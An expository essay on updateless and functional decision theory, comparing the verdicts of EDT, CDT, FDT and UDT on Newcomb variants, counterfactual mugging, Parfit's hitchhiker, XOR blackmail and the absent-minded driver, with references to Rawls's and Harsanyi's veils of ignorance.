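# What an agent should forget, keep or learn when choosing a policy from behind a veil of ignorance

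## Newcomb's problem, policies and the veil of ignorance

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The usual method is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. These probabilities normally reflect everything the agent knows, so a doctor who has read a patient's test result takes it into account when prescribing.

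Some decision theorists think an agent should not always use everything it knows. They describe problems, most of them involving someone who can predict the agent's choices, in which agents who always use all their knowledge tend to end up worse off than agents who don't. They propose that the agent compare policies as if it did not know certain facts, then follow the best one. This standpoint is called the veil of ignorance, a term borrowed from political philosophy. Its advocates disagree about which facts the agent should set aside, and their opponents argue that it should set aside none. Most of the cases both sides rely on are variations on Newcomb's problem, which reached philosophers in 1969.

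### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it (Yudkowsky, 2010, *Timeless Decision Theory*). A predictor sets two boxes before an agent. The small box is transparent and holds $1,000. The large box is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already forecast the choice and gone away. It put the million in the large box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Suppose the forecasts are right 99% of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, the agent knows all of this, and each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last.

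| | Large box full | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the expected value of their outcomes, given that the agent does the act. One-boxing is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. The expected value of two-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box, and would still do so if the predictor were much less accurate. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* puts the break-even accuracy at 50.05%.

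Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. The predictor has gone, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the large box. Let *p* be the probability that the box is full. CDT holds *p* fixed while comparing the acts, so one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a large box that has no back, and a friend who can look inside but cannot signal. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the large one alone.

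Critics of CDT object that its followers nearly always leave with $1,000 while one-boxers nearly always leave with a million. Causal theorists accept the figures but deny that they count against CDT. They say the predictor pays people to be irrational, much as an eccentric might pay people to believe that the sky is green. The philosopher James Joyce, in a reply that Barnett reports, adds that the critics compare the wrong amounts, because an agent standing before the boxes is choosing between some fixed sum *N* and *N* + $1,000, not between a thousand and a million. Barnett grants this and still favours one-boxing, because the agent also knows, when choosing, that the prediction reliably matches whatever the agent does.

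Both camps agree that if the agent could irrevocably resolve to take one box before the predictor examined it, the resolution would cause the predictor to fill the large box. As Yudkowsky points out, a causal decision theorist would therefore have good reason to make that resolution. So followers of CDT favour one-boxing if they consider the problem before the predictor examines them, but two-boxing if they consider it afterwards. Much of what follows depends on whether an agent who made no resolution should act as if it had.

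### Procedures, policies and priors

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Barnett credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent ranks the possible outputs of its decision procedure, taking into account every place where that procedure is run or predicted. A good predictor has to work out, by simulation or otherwise, what the procedure will output. An FDT agent therefore treats the prediction as depending on its choice, even though the choice does not cause the prediction, and takes one box.

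FDT can differ from EDT when a choice is evidence of something that has nothing to do with predicting that choice. Yudkowsky imagines a study in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of people who do not. The cause is a gene that makes its carriers prone both to abscesses and to chewing gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die this way. Among non-carriers, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers do. Chewing protects people in both groups, but learning that one is going to chew is bad news because it suggests that one has the gene. An agent who follows CDT chews. On the standard reading, an agent who follows EDT abstains, although some defenders of EDT dispute this. An agent who follows FDT chews, because the gene neither runs the agent's decision procedure nor predicts its output.

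Updateless decision theory (UDT) needs a few more terms, and a case with no predictor in it will serve to fix them:

- Before looking outside, Ann gives rain a probability of 30%. She sees a dark sky and raises it to 80%.
- Her rule is to take an umbrella if the sky is dark and to leave it at home if the sky is clear. Today she takes it.

The 30% is Ann's *prior*, the probability she assigns before taking the observation into account. Moving to 80% is *updating*, or conditioning. Taking the umbrella today is an *act*. Her rule is a *policy*, because it assigns an act to every observation she might make, including the clear sky she did not see.

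Ann could reach her decision by either of two routes. She could update first and then pick the best act, or she could pick the best policy by her prior and then do what it prescribes for a dark sky. The answers agree, and the reason can be read off the formula for the value of a policy:

expected utility of a policy = the sum, over every possible observation *o*, of P(*o*) × (expected utility, given *o*, of the act that the policy assigns to *o*)

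Ann's policy does not affect how likely a dark sky is, and what she would do under a clear sky does not affect how she fares under a dark one. She therefore maximizes the sum by maximizing each term separately, which means choosing the best act for each observation, as she would if she updated first. The argument fails if the probability of an observation depends on the policy, or if the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another, and a predictor can cause both.

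The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed UDT for such cases. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, then does what that policy prescribes for whatever it observes. Theories of this kind are called *updateless*, whereas CDT and EDT in their usual forms are *updateful*, meaning that they evaluate acts using probabilities conditioned on everything the agent has observed.

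In Newcomb's original problem, an updateless agent has nothing to set aside. The large box is opaque, so every agent sees the same thing, a closed large box beside an open small one. With only one possible observation, the only two policies are to take the large box alone or to take both, and these are also the two available acts. CDT and its rivals disagree in this problem about how the forecast bears on the choice. Whether an agent should ever disregard an observation is a separate question, which arises when the large box is transparent.

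### The transparent problem

Barnett traces the idea of making the contents visible to a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and says it strengthens the intuition in favour of two-boxing. An agent who sees a million dollars in the large box no longer needs *p*, because the agent knows the choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000.

EDT loses its reason for one-boxing once the agent sees that the box is full. The Arbital entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains that one-boxing cannot be further good news about a box the agent has already seen to be full. If the agent imagines taking both boxes, it would naturally conclude that the predictor has made a mistake, not that the million is an illusion. So EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. However, an agent disposed to follow that recommendation will seldom see a full box.

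The transparent problem needs a more careful statement than the opaque one. The predictor can't always follow the rule of filling the large box exactly when the agent will take only that box, because the agent's choice may now depend on what it sees. Arbital gives the example of a contrary agent that takes both boxes if it sees that the large one is full, and only the large one if it sees that it is empty. With this agent, the predictor breaks the rule whether it fills the box or leaves it empty. An agent that takes only the large box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty causes a milder difficulty, because the predictor would be right either way.

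The cure is to base the forecast on what the agent would do after one named observation. There are two ways of doing this, and they make two different problems:

- **Version A.** The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box *on seeing it full*.
- **Version B.** The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box *on seeing it empty*.

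Two possible observations and two acts give four policies. The table shows the state of the large box that each policy requires if the predictor makes no mistakes.

| On seeing it full, take | On seeing it empty, take | Rule with no named observation | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large box only | large box only | full | full | full |
| large box only | both | full or empty | full | empty |
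| both | large box only | impossible | empty | full |
| both | both | empty | empty | empty |

Arbital describes version A. Version B is odder because its test concerns what an agent would do on seeing that the large box is empty. An agent who takes only the large box then gets nothing and gives up $1,000, but the predictor rewards agents who would do this by making them unlikely to face an empty box. In both versions, agents who consider only the money in view take both boxes, whether they see the large box full or empty. Comparing policies by the prior gives different answers.

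Both versions keep the 99% accuracy of the original. If the predictor could not err, an agent in version A who saw a full box and thought about taking both would be considering something impossible, and Arbital allows for error partly to avoid this complication. The predictor's record is also harder to check than in the opaque problem. In version A the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so the forecast can be tested only when the box is full. People who find the box empty may protest that they would have taken only that box had it been full, but nothing they do now can show whether they are right.

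### The veil of ignorance

In these problems, someone who judges policies by the prior reasons as if they still did not know what is in the box. The phrase "veil of ignorance" for this kind of restriction comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it for a different purpose. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would agree on for their society if none of them could tailor the principles to their own advantage. He imagines them reaching this agreement behind a veil, where they do not know their class or social status, their intelligence or strength, their plan of life and idea of what is good, or even whether they are averse to risk. They also do not know how rich or developed their society is, or which generation they belong to.

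Rawls's parties still understand politics, economics and human psychology, and he allows them any general fact that bears on the choice of principles. The only particular fact they know is that their society is subject to the "circumstances of justice", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes as moderate scarcity and limited altruism. The test for sorting facts is thus fairly clear. The veil hides whatever would set people at odds or let them exploit their luck, and the parties keep their knowledge of the general laws that any workable principle must respect.

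Rawls finds the veil of ignorance implicit in Kant and notes a similar restriction in a 1953 article by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi's chooser knows far more than Rawls's parties do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances and is ignorant only of which person he or she is. The essay *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's condition that the chooser have "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". In a society of two, an arrangement that gives one person a utility of 10 and the other a utility of 2 therefore has an expected utility of 6 for the chooser, which is better than an arrangement that gives each of them 5. Harsanyi concluded that a rational and impartial chooser maximises average utility. Rawls, whose veil hides more, argued for equal basic liberties and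 for allowing economic inequalities only where they most benefit the worst off.

Barnett applies the phrase to a single agent, asking where to draw the veil over observations the agent makes after its policy is in place and before it acts. The decision-theoretic veil is closer to Harsanyi's than to Rawls's, since the chooser keeps a full description of the possibilities and their probabilities, and sets aside only which one is actual. Behind Rawls's veil or Harsanyi's, the chooser might turn out to be any of several people, all of whom exist, and some of whom will lose so that others can gain. Behind this one, the chooser is the same agent, with the same known wants, in every possible situation. The agent who sees a full box and the agent who sees an empty one have no competing claims on each other, and only one of those situations is actual in a single game. Fairness between persons, Rawls's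 main reason for a veil, therefore doesn't support this one. Its advocates have to show that it is in the agent's own interest or that rationality requires it. The weights also differ, because the agent uses its prior, which need not make the situations equally likely.

Some of Rawls's remarks also apply to updateless agents. Rawls says a person can take up his standpoint at any time by reasoning within its restrictions, so nobody has to lose any memories. An updateless agent likewise remembers what is in the box but ignores it while comparing policies, then uses it to see which part of the policy applies. Rawls also wanted the veil to make the same information available at all times, so that it would not matter when anyone took up the standpoint. An agent who always judges policies by one fixed prior is similarly stable, unlike the CDT agent who favours one-boxing on Monday and two-boxing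 on Friday.

Rawls's test for which facts to set aside does not carry over to Newcomb's problem. In the transparent version, the agent is to set aside the contents of the large box but keep the predictor's rule and its 99% accuracy, which it needs to compare the policies. This looks like Rawls's distinction between particular and general facts, but he drew that distinction to stop people from exploiting their luck at one another's expense. That reason does not apply here, because there is only one agent.

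## How the verdicts change when an observation is set aside

An agent that has just observed something can choose its act by either of two rules. Write *o* for the observation, *a* for an act and π for a policy, with E for expected value, U for utility and a vertical bar for "given". The rules are then:

updateful rule: choose the *a* that maximizes E(U | *o*, *a*)

updateless rule: choose the π that maximizes E(U | π), then do what π assigns to *o*

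The rules agreed for Ann and her umbrella. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* explains that they can disagree when an agent's payoff depends on what it would do after any observation it might make, not only the one it actually makes. An updateless agent can cope with such problems, and the four below are all of this kind.

### Dai's proposal

According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009, before the theory had a name. Dai pictures the agent as an algorithm, *S*. It receives an input *X*, which contains everything the agent remembers and perceives, and has to return an output *Y*. The world is a program that runs *S* somewhere inside it. The program may also contain other things whose behaviour depends on what *S* returns, such as a predictor. Since the agent may not know which program describes its world, it considers a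 whole list of them and has preferences about how each one runs. For every possible *Y* it calculates:

expected utility of *Y* = the sum, over every way *E* in which the programs might run, of P(*E* if *S* returns *Y* on input *X*) × U(*E*)

It then returns the *Y* with the highest total. Dai leaves the probabilities to a "mathematical intuition" that estimates what would follow from each output, and admits that nobody yet knows how this intuition should work.

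The agent never replaces its prior with probabilities conditioned on *X*. It uses *X* only to ask what would follow from returning *Y* on that input. Some programs on the list never give *S* the input *X* and run the same way whatever *S* would return on it. These programs add the same amount to the total for every *Y*, so the agent can ignore them without lowering their probability to zero.

In ordinary cases, choosing a policy without updating on an observation has the same effect as updating. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is highest on average when its probabilities match the frequencies. The best answer before the first draw is 1/2. After that draw, *S* receives the input "red" only in the half of the possible orders that begin with a red ball. The next ball is red in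 4/9 of those orders, so 4/9 is the best answer to that input. An agent that conditioned on the red ball would give the same answer.

Dai's original formula picks the best output for one input at a time, so an agent that uses it may fail to coordinate its answers to different inputs. Suppose a predictor pays the agent $10 if it would press one of two buttons on seeing a red light and the other on seeing a green light. An agent that sees red and considers only its answer to red has to guess what it would do on green. Its reasons are the same for both colours, so it may well press the left button each time and get nothing. An agent that compares whole policies picks either "left on red, right on green" or the reverse, and earns $10 by following it.

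Dai later revised the theory so that it compares whole policies, and called the new version UDT1.1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states it formally. The agent considers every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, which is to say every policy, and calculates:

expected utility of *f* = the sum, over every *E*, of P(*E* if *S* implements *f*) × U(*E*)

The calculation is the same whatever the agent has observed. Once the agent has found the best mapping, it looks up the output for its actual input and never needs to calculate an expected utility again. The UDT verdicts below come from this version.

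### The transparent problem in numbers

In version A of the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if it saw the large box full, and in version B, what the agent would do if it saw that box empty. Suppose the forecast is right 99% of the time, whatever policy the agent follows.

By the updateful rule, CDT and EDT take both boxes in either version, whatever they see. The updateless rule compares the four policies:

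| On seeing it full, take | On seeing it empty, take | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| large box only | large box only | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| large box only | both | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| both | large box only | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| both | both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The best policy in version A is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. The predictor foresees 99% of the time that the agent would take only the large box if it were full, and so fills it. Otherwise the agent finds it empty and collects $1,000. The expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Always taking both boxes has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

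In version B, the best policy is to take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty, which yields 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,990. The predictor does not consider what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so the agent can take the extra $1,000 without penalty. It gives up $1,000 only in the 1% of games where the predictor is wrong, at an expected cost of $10. But in those games, the agent sees that the large box is empty, still leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

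In both versions, an agent who sets the contents aside when choosing a policy still acts differently depending on what they are. The best of the four policies in each version is the worst in the other, so an agent who forgot or set aside which rule the predictor follows could not tell after which observation to make the sacrifice.

If the predictor is perfect, EDT can't calculate the expected value of taking both boxes in version A given that the large one is full. EDT averages over the cases in which the agent sees a full box and takes both, but there are no such cases, so the formula divides by zero. Barnett notes that EDT by convention dismisses any act of zero probability, which would leave taking only the large box as the agent's one option.

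EDT no longer has to divide by zero if the predictor sometimes errs. Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it would take both boxes if it saw that the large one was full. The probability that the large box is full and the agent takes both is then 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so the expected value of taking both is 0.005 × $1,001,000 ÷ 0.005 = $1,001,000. Because the 0.005 cancels, EDT recommends both boxes however rare the errors are, as long as they can happen. In version B, a perfect predictor causes the same division by zero when the large box is empty, because an agent who would take only that box never sees it empty.

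CDT faces a different obstacle, because a CDT agent still takes both boxes if it ignores what it sees and compares policies after the predictor has gone. It holds fixed the probability *p* that the large box is full, so changing its response to a full box from one box to two gains *p* × $1,000 and loses nothing. CDT also takes both boxes in the opaque problem, where the agent can't see what the large box contains, so the observation isn't what makes it two-box. To get the higher payoffs in the table, the agent must also treat the forecast as depending on its policy.

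Barnett proposes a version of CDT that does this. In *policy-based causal decision theory*, the agent's policy is a cause of both the forecast and the act, and the agent asks what would follow if it had been the kind of agent with a different policy. In version A, this agent takes only the large box, and the theory uses only ordinary causes to reach that verdict.

### How FDT treats an observation

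Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write all three theories as formulas that differ in only a few symbols. With the agent's model of the world left implicit, each theory chooses the *a* that maximizes:

EDT: E(U | *o*, act = *a*)

CDT: E(U | *o*, do(act = *a*))

FDT: E(U | do(FDT(*o*) = *a*))

The expression do(…) means that the agent imagines setting something to a given value and works out what happens to everything that depends on it, holding the rest fixed. A CDT agent imagines changing its physical act, while an FDT agent imagines changing FDT(*o*), the output of its decision procedure on input *o*. Changing that output would also change the forecast of any predictor who has modelled the procedure.

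The formulas for EDT and CDT treat the observation *o* as a known fact, alongside the act. In FDT's formula, *o* appears only inside FDT(*o*), where it specifies which output the agent is choosing. An FDT agent that sees a full box therefore chooses the output for "full", but does not assume the box is full when it works out the consequences of that choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through version A with an FDT agent named Fiona. Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty. If her procedure outputs "take only the large box" when she sees it full, she expects $990,000 + *q* × $10. If it outputs "take both", she expects $10,010 + *q* × $990. The table's four values for version A are these amounts at *q* = 1 ($990,010 and $11,000) and at *q* = 0 ($990,000 and $10,010). So Fiona takes only the large box. Although she has seen that it is full, when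 she imagines taking both, she imagines a world in which she would probably have seen it empty.

The paper's printed expression for this problem includes the condition that the box is full. The paper's general formula and its calculation both omit that condition, and adding it would reverse the verdict. If Fiona took the full box as given, two-boxing would be worth $1,001,000 to her, as it is to followers of CDT and EDT.

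The same formula applies to version B. Fiona's output for "full" doesn't affect the forecast, so she takes both boxes when she sees a full one. Her output for "empty" does affect it, so she takes only the empty box when she sees one.

This form of FDT chooses one output at a time, as Dai's original theory does. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that compares policies, but that the difference matters only in certain multi-agent problems, none of which they discuss. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on FDT, describes the theory as a generalization of Dai's.

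### Counterfactual mugging

In the transparent problem, the agent's policy affects how likely it is to see a full box. The two rules can also disagree when the policy doesn't affect what the agent is likely to see. Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard example, counterfactual mugging, in March 2009, five months before Dai's post.

A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $5. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows all this and trusts the predictor, which never errs. The coin has landed heads. Should the agent pay the $5?

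Under the updateful rule, paying is worth −$5 and refusing is worth $0, because the million was on offer only if the coin landed tails, and it did not. CDT and EDT therefore refuse. Adding noise does not help, because neither act is evidence about the coin. Under the updateless rule, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$5) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50 and the policy of refusing is worth $0, so UDT pays.

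The predictor does not have to be perfect. If it is equally accurate about payers and refusers, paying is the better policy whenever its accuracy is above 50.00025%. The fairness of the coin matters more, because the policy of paying would lose $5 if the coin could only land heads.

Dai's post shows how the formula reaches this answer. In Dai's version the stakes are $100 and $10,000, and the agent starts with $100. The program has one run for heads and one for tails. In the heads run, the program gives *S* the input "heads" and takes $100 if *S* agrees to pay. In the tails run, it instead calls a routine that predicts how *S* would respond to that input. The agent's answer to "heads" therefore affects both runs, and both count. Paying leaves the agent with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

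In a reply to readers of *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) describes the two outcomes of the coin as two universes whose weights never change. The agent looks for the answer that does best across both, and learning which universe it is in doesn't change the weighted sum.

FDT gives the same verdict. When the agent imagines its procedure returning "pay" for the input "heads", the predictor's forecast changes to match, but the coin's odds stay even. FDT does not condition on heads, so the agent still weights the million by one half.

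An agent who pays after heads ends up $5 poorer and gets nothing from the policy in this game, whereas a one-boxer in version A who leaves $1,000 behind next to a full box still gets a million. The policy of paying makes money only on average over both outcomes of the toss, and the coin has already landed. Even so, LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents who follow CDT or EDT would see the value of agreeing to pay if someone asked them before the toss.

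### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She offers to take the agent to the city in exchange for $1,000, which it would withdraw from a cash machine there. She cannot enforce the bargain, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The agent has now reached the city and must decide whether to pay.

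Under the updateful rule, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth $0, because the agent is already safe. CDT and EDT agents both refuse. An agent that knows it would refuse can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver nearly always leaves it behind.

By the updateless rule, the agent sets aside the fact that it is in the city and compares the two policies:

paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

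refusing: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

UDT pays. So does FDT, because the driver's judgement depends on what the agent's procedure would output on reaching the city.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that paying the driver is precisely equivalent to taking only the large box in version A, and the values match once $1,001,000 is added to every outcome of the hitchhiker problem. Paying then goes from −$10,990 to $990,010, which is the value in version A of taking only the large box when it is full. Not paying goes from −$990,000 to $11,000, which is the value of taking both boxes when the large one is full. Both version A values assume that the agent takes both boxes when the large one is empty. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and being left in the desert corresponds to seeing an empty one, except that the agent in the desert has nothing left to choose.

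Many people would still pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the way the problems are described may explain this. One problem draws attention to money left on a table and the other to death in a desert, where refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But someone who distrusts the intuition for taking both boxes on these grounds has as much reason to distrust the one for paying. Not everyone accepts that the policy with the higher average is the rational one, either. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, calls taking both transparent boxes rational while granting that most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

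### XOR blackmail

In the cases so far, setting the observation aside leads the agent to give up money it could have kept. In XOR blackmail, it leads an agent that follows EDT to keep money it would otherwise give up. XOR means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A predictor who is greedy but honest, and never wrong, finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

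- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The agent has received the letter, which explains all this. An agent who follows EDT reasons that if it pays, the house must be free of termites and it loses only $1,000, but if it refuses, the house must have termites and it loses $1,000,000. So it pays. Even though the predictor is perfect, the problem of zero probabilities does not arise, because both payers and refusers can receive a letter.

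Defenders of EDT answer problems like the chewing-gum study with the tickle defence, which holds that an agent who can observe its own urge to chew learns nothing more about its genes from the chewing itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say this defence doesn't help here, because an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly.

Now let the agent set the letter aside. Suppose that by its prior there is a 10% chance of termites, and that its policy is no evidence about them either way. Payers receive the letter whenever they have no termites, and refusers receive it whenever they do:

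| Policy | When the letter comes | Expected cost of termites | Expected payment to the predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | no termites (90%) | $100,000 | $900 | $100,900 |
| Refuse | termites (10%) | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

Termites are equally likely under both policies, so paying is worse by $900. EDT refuses under the updateless rule, and so does UDT. The letter is always good news for a payer and bad news for a refuser, but the policy affects only which kind of news arrives.

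A CDT agent refuses to pay whether or not it takes the letter into account. The letter may change how likely the agent thinks termites are, but the agent holds that probability fixed when it compares paying with refusing, so paying only loses it another $1,000.

FDT also refuses, because the output of the agent's procedure affects the forecast and whether the letter arrives, but not whether the house has termites. This result depends on leaving the letter out of the formula. If an FDT agent took the letter's arrival as given, it would conclude that the house had no termites when it imagined its procedure returning "pay", and that the house had them when it imagined "refuse". It would then pay, for much the same reason as an EDT agent.

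### Verdicts by theory

The table gives each theory's verdict when the agent must act: on seeing a full box in version A, on seeing an empty one in version B, after heads, in the city, and with the letter in hand. It assumes that the transparent and hitchhiker problems are noisy enough for EDT to have a verdict. CDT has two rows with the observation set aside, because its answer depends on whether the agent holds the forecast fixed or, as Barnett proposes, treats its policy as a cause of the forecast. FDT as defined never conditions on the observation, so the row in which it does shows the verdicts with that condition added to its formula.

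In these problems, EDT gives the same verdict as FDT once the agent sets the observation aside. The two theories still differ on the chewing gum problem, where the agent has no observation to set aside. On the standard reading of that problem, an EDT agent abstains and an FDT agent chews.

| Theory | Version A, full | Version B, empty | Counterfactual mugging | Parfit's hitchhiker | XOR blackmail |
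|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, given the observation | both | both | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| CDT, observation set aside, forecast held fixed | both | both | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| CDT, observation set aside, policy causes forecast | large box only | large box only | pay | pay | refuse |
| EDT, given the observation | both | both | refuse | refuse | pay |
| EDT, observation set aside | large box only | large box only | pay | pay | refuse |
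| FDT, with the observation added | both | both | refuse | refuse | pay |
| FDT, as defined | large box only | large box only | pay | pay | refuse |
| UDT | large box only | large box only | pay | pay | refuse |

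## Setting a fact aside, losing it and refusing to learn it

People sometimes say that an agent who chooses its policy by the prior forgets what it has seen, which can mean any of three things. The agent *sets aside* a fact if it leaves the fact out when comparing policies but can still act on it. It *forgets* a fact if it loses it from memory, so that its act can no longer depend on it. It *refuses to learn* a fact if it avoids finding it out, for instance by keeping its eyes shut. UDT requires only setting aside, and the difference affects the payoffs.

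In version A of the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. An agent that looks and then loses all memory of what it saw has to act the same way whether the box is full or empty. Its best policy is always to take only the large box, which has an expected value of $990,000. An agent that only sets aside what it saw can still take both boxes when the large one is empty, which raises its expected winnings to $990,010. In version B, the agent that forgot expects $990 less than the best policy would earn, because it leaves $1,000 beside a full box in 99% of games.

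An agent who follows EDT would still gain from amnesia. With its memory intact, it takes both boxes and expects $11,000. Once it has forgotten what it saw, it is in much the same position as in the opaque problem, so it takes one box and expects $990,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes either way and gains nothing by forgetting. In counterfactual mugging, amnesia is hardly possible, since the agent can infer from the request for $5 how the coin landed.

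### The absent-minded driver

Memory loss also causes trouble where there is no predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home on the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

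If he must plan either to exit or to drive on, without randomizing, he cannot get home. If he plans to exit, he will take the first exit, so he plans to drive on and end up at the motel. When he reaches a junction, however, he reasons that his plan takes him past both, so he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the motel is worth. He wants to change his plan although his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would reach a junction.

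He can do better by leaving the act to chance. If he drives on with probability *p* at each junction, his expected payoff is:

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. But the conflict returns when he reaches a junction. Under this plan he reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so he gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to being at the first. If he now reconsiders *p* for the rest of the journey, he calculates:

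0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*)

The best value of *p* is now 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, while keeping to 2/3 seems to be worth 1.6. Yet a driver who drove on with probability 1/3 at every junction would average only 1. The only value of *p* that the driver would not want to change on reconsidering in this way is 4/9, which averages about 1.19, still less than 4/3.

The calculation at the junction uses a belief that depends on the plan. The driver gets 0.6 by assuming that he drives on two-thirds of the time, then holds it fixed while imagining that he drives on one-third of the time. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that standard decision theory, as Leonard Savage formulated it, requires the possible states of the world to be independent of the agent's act. But whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what he does at the first. Similarly, whether the agent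 in the transparent Newcomb problem sees a full box depends on its policy.

The conflict disappears if the driver treats his behaviour at the other junction as fixed. If he assumes that he drives on there with probability 2/3, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan passes this test, though they regard this way of thinking as only one of two reasonable ones at the junction. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that planning and acting call for different considerations but deny that there is any paradox. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* recommends describing such problems so that the agent never confuses two decisions on the same route.

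A plan can pass the test and still be poor. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an agent who makes two moves and forgets the first before making the second. A poor pair of moves can pass because changing either one alone would not help. Dai's original formula could fail in the same way with the red and green lights. An agent who compares whole plans avoids this failure. A driver who follows UDT would choose *p* = 2/3 in the bar and never need to work out which junction he had reached. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best initial plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

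### When remembering helps

A driver who could remember would pass the first exit, take the second and get 4 instead of 4/3. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, call the ratio of these payoffs, here 3, the *value of recall*. They prove that it is never below 1 for a single player who plays optimally, since players can always ignore what they remember.

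They attribute all of such a player's losses from forgetting to two sources. One is absentmindedness in the driver's sense, where the player meets the same situation twice without knowing it. In their example, Lenny has to choose left several times and then right the same number of times, but his memory is wiped after each choice. Over four rounds he can do no better than toss a coin each time, which succeeds with probability 1/16. With his memory intact he would always succeed. The other source is chance. Dory sees which of *n* equally likely options was picked at random and has to copy it twice, but she has forgotten it by the second time. She succeeds with probability 1/*n*.

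Berker and colleagues also give an upper limit on how many times memory can multiply a player's payoff. For a problem without chance moves, they multiply each outcome's payoff by a probability with which the forgetful player could reach it, then divide the highest payoff by the largest of these products. The driver can reach home with probability 1/4 by tossing a fair coin at each junction, and the motel with certainty by always driving on. Home has a payoff of 4 and the motel a payoff of 1, so both products are 1, and memory could multiply his payoff by at most 4.

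These results assume that the player finds the best strategy. Berker and colleagues give a one-player example in which memory allows a bad but stable pattern of choices. The player avoids a branch because it would choose badly there, and never corrects that choice because it never visits the branch. The conditions they associate with CDT and EDT test one decision at a time, and this pattern satisfies both.

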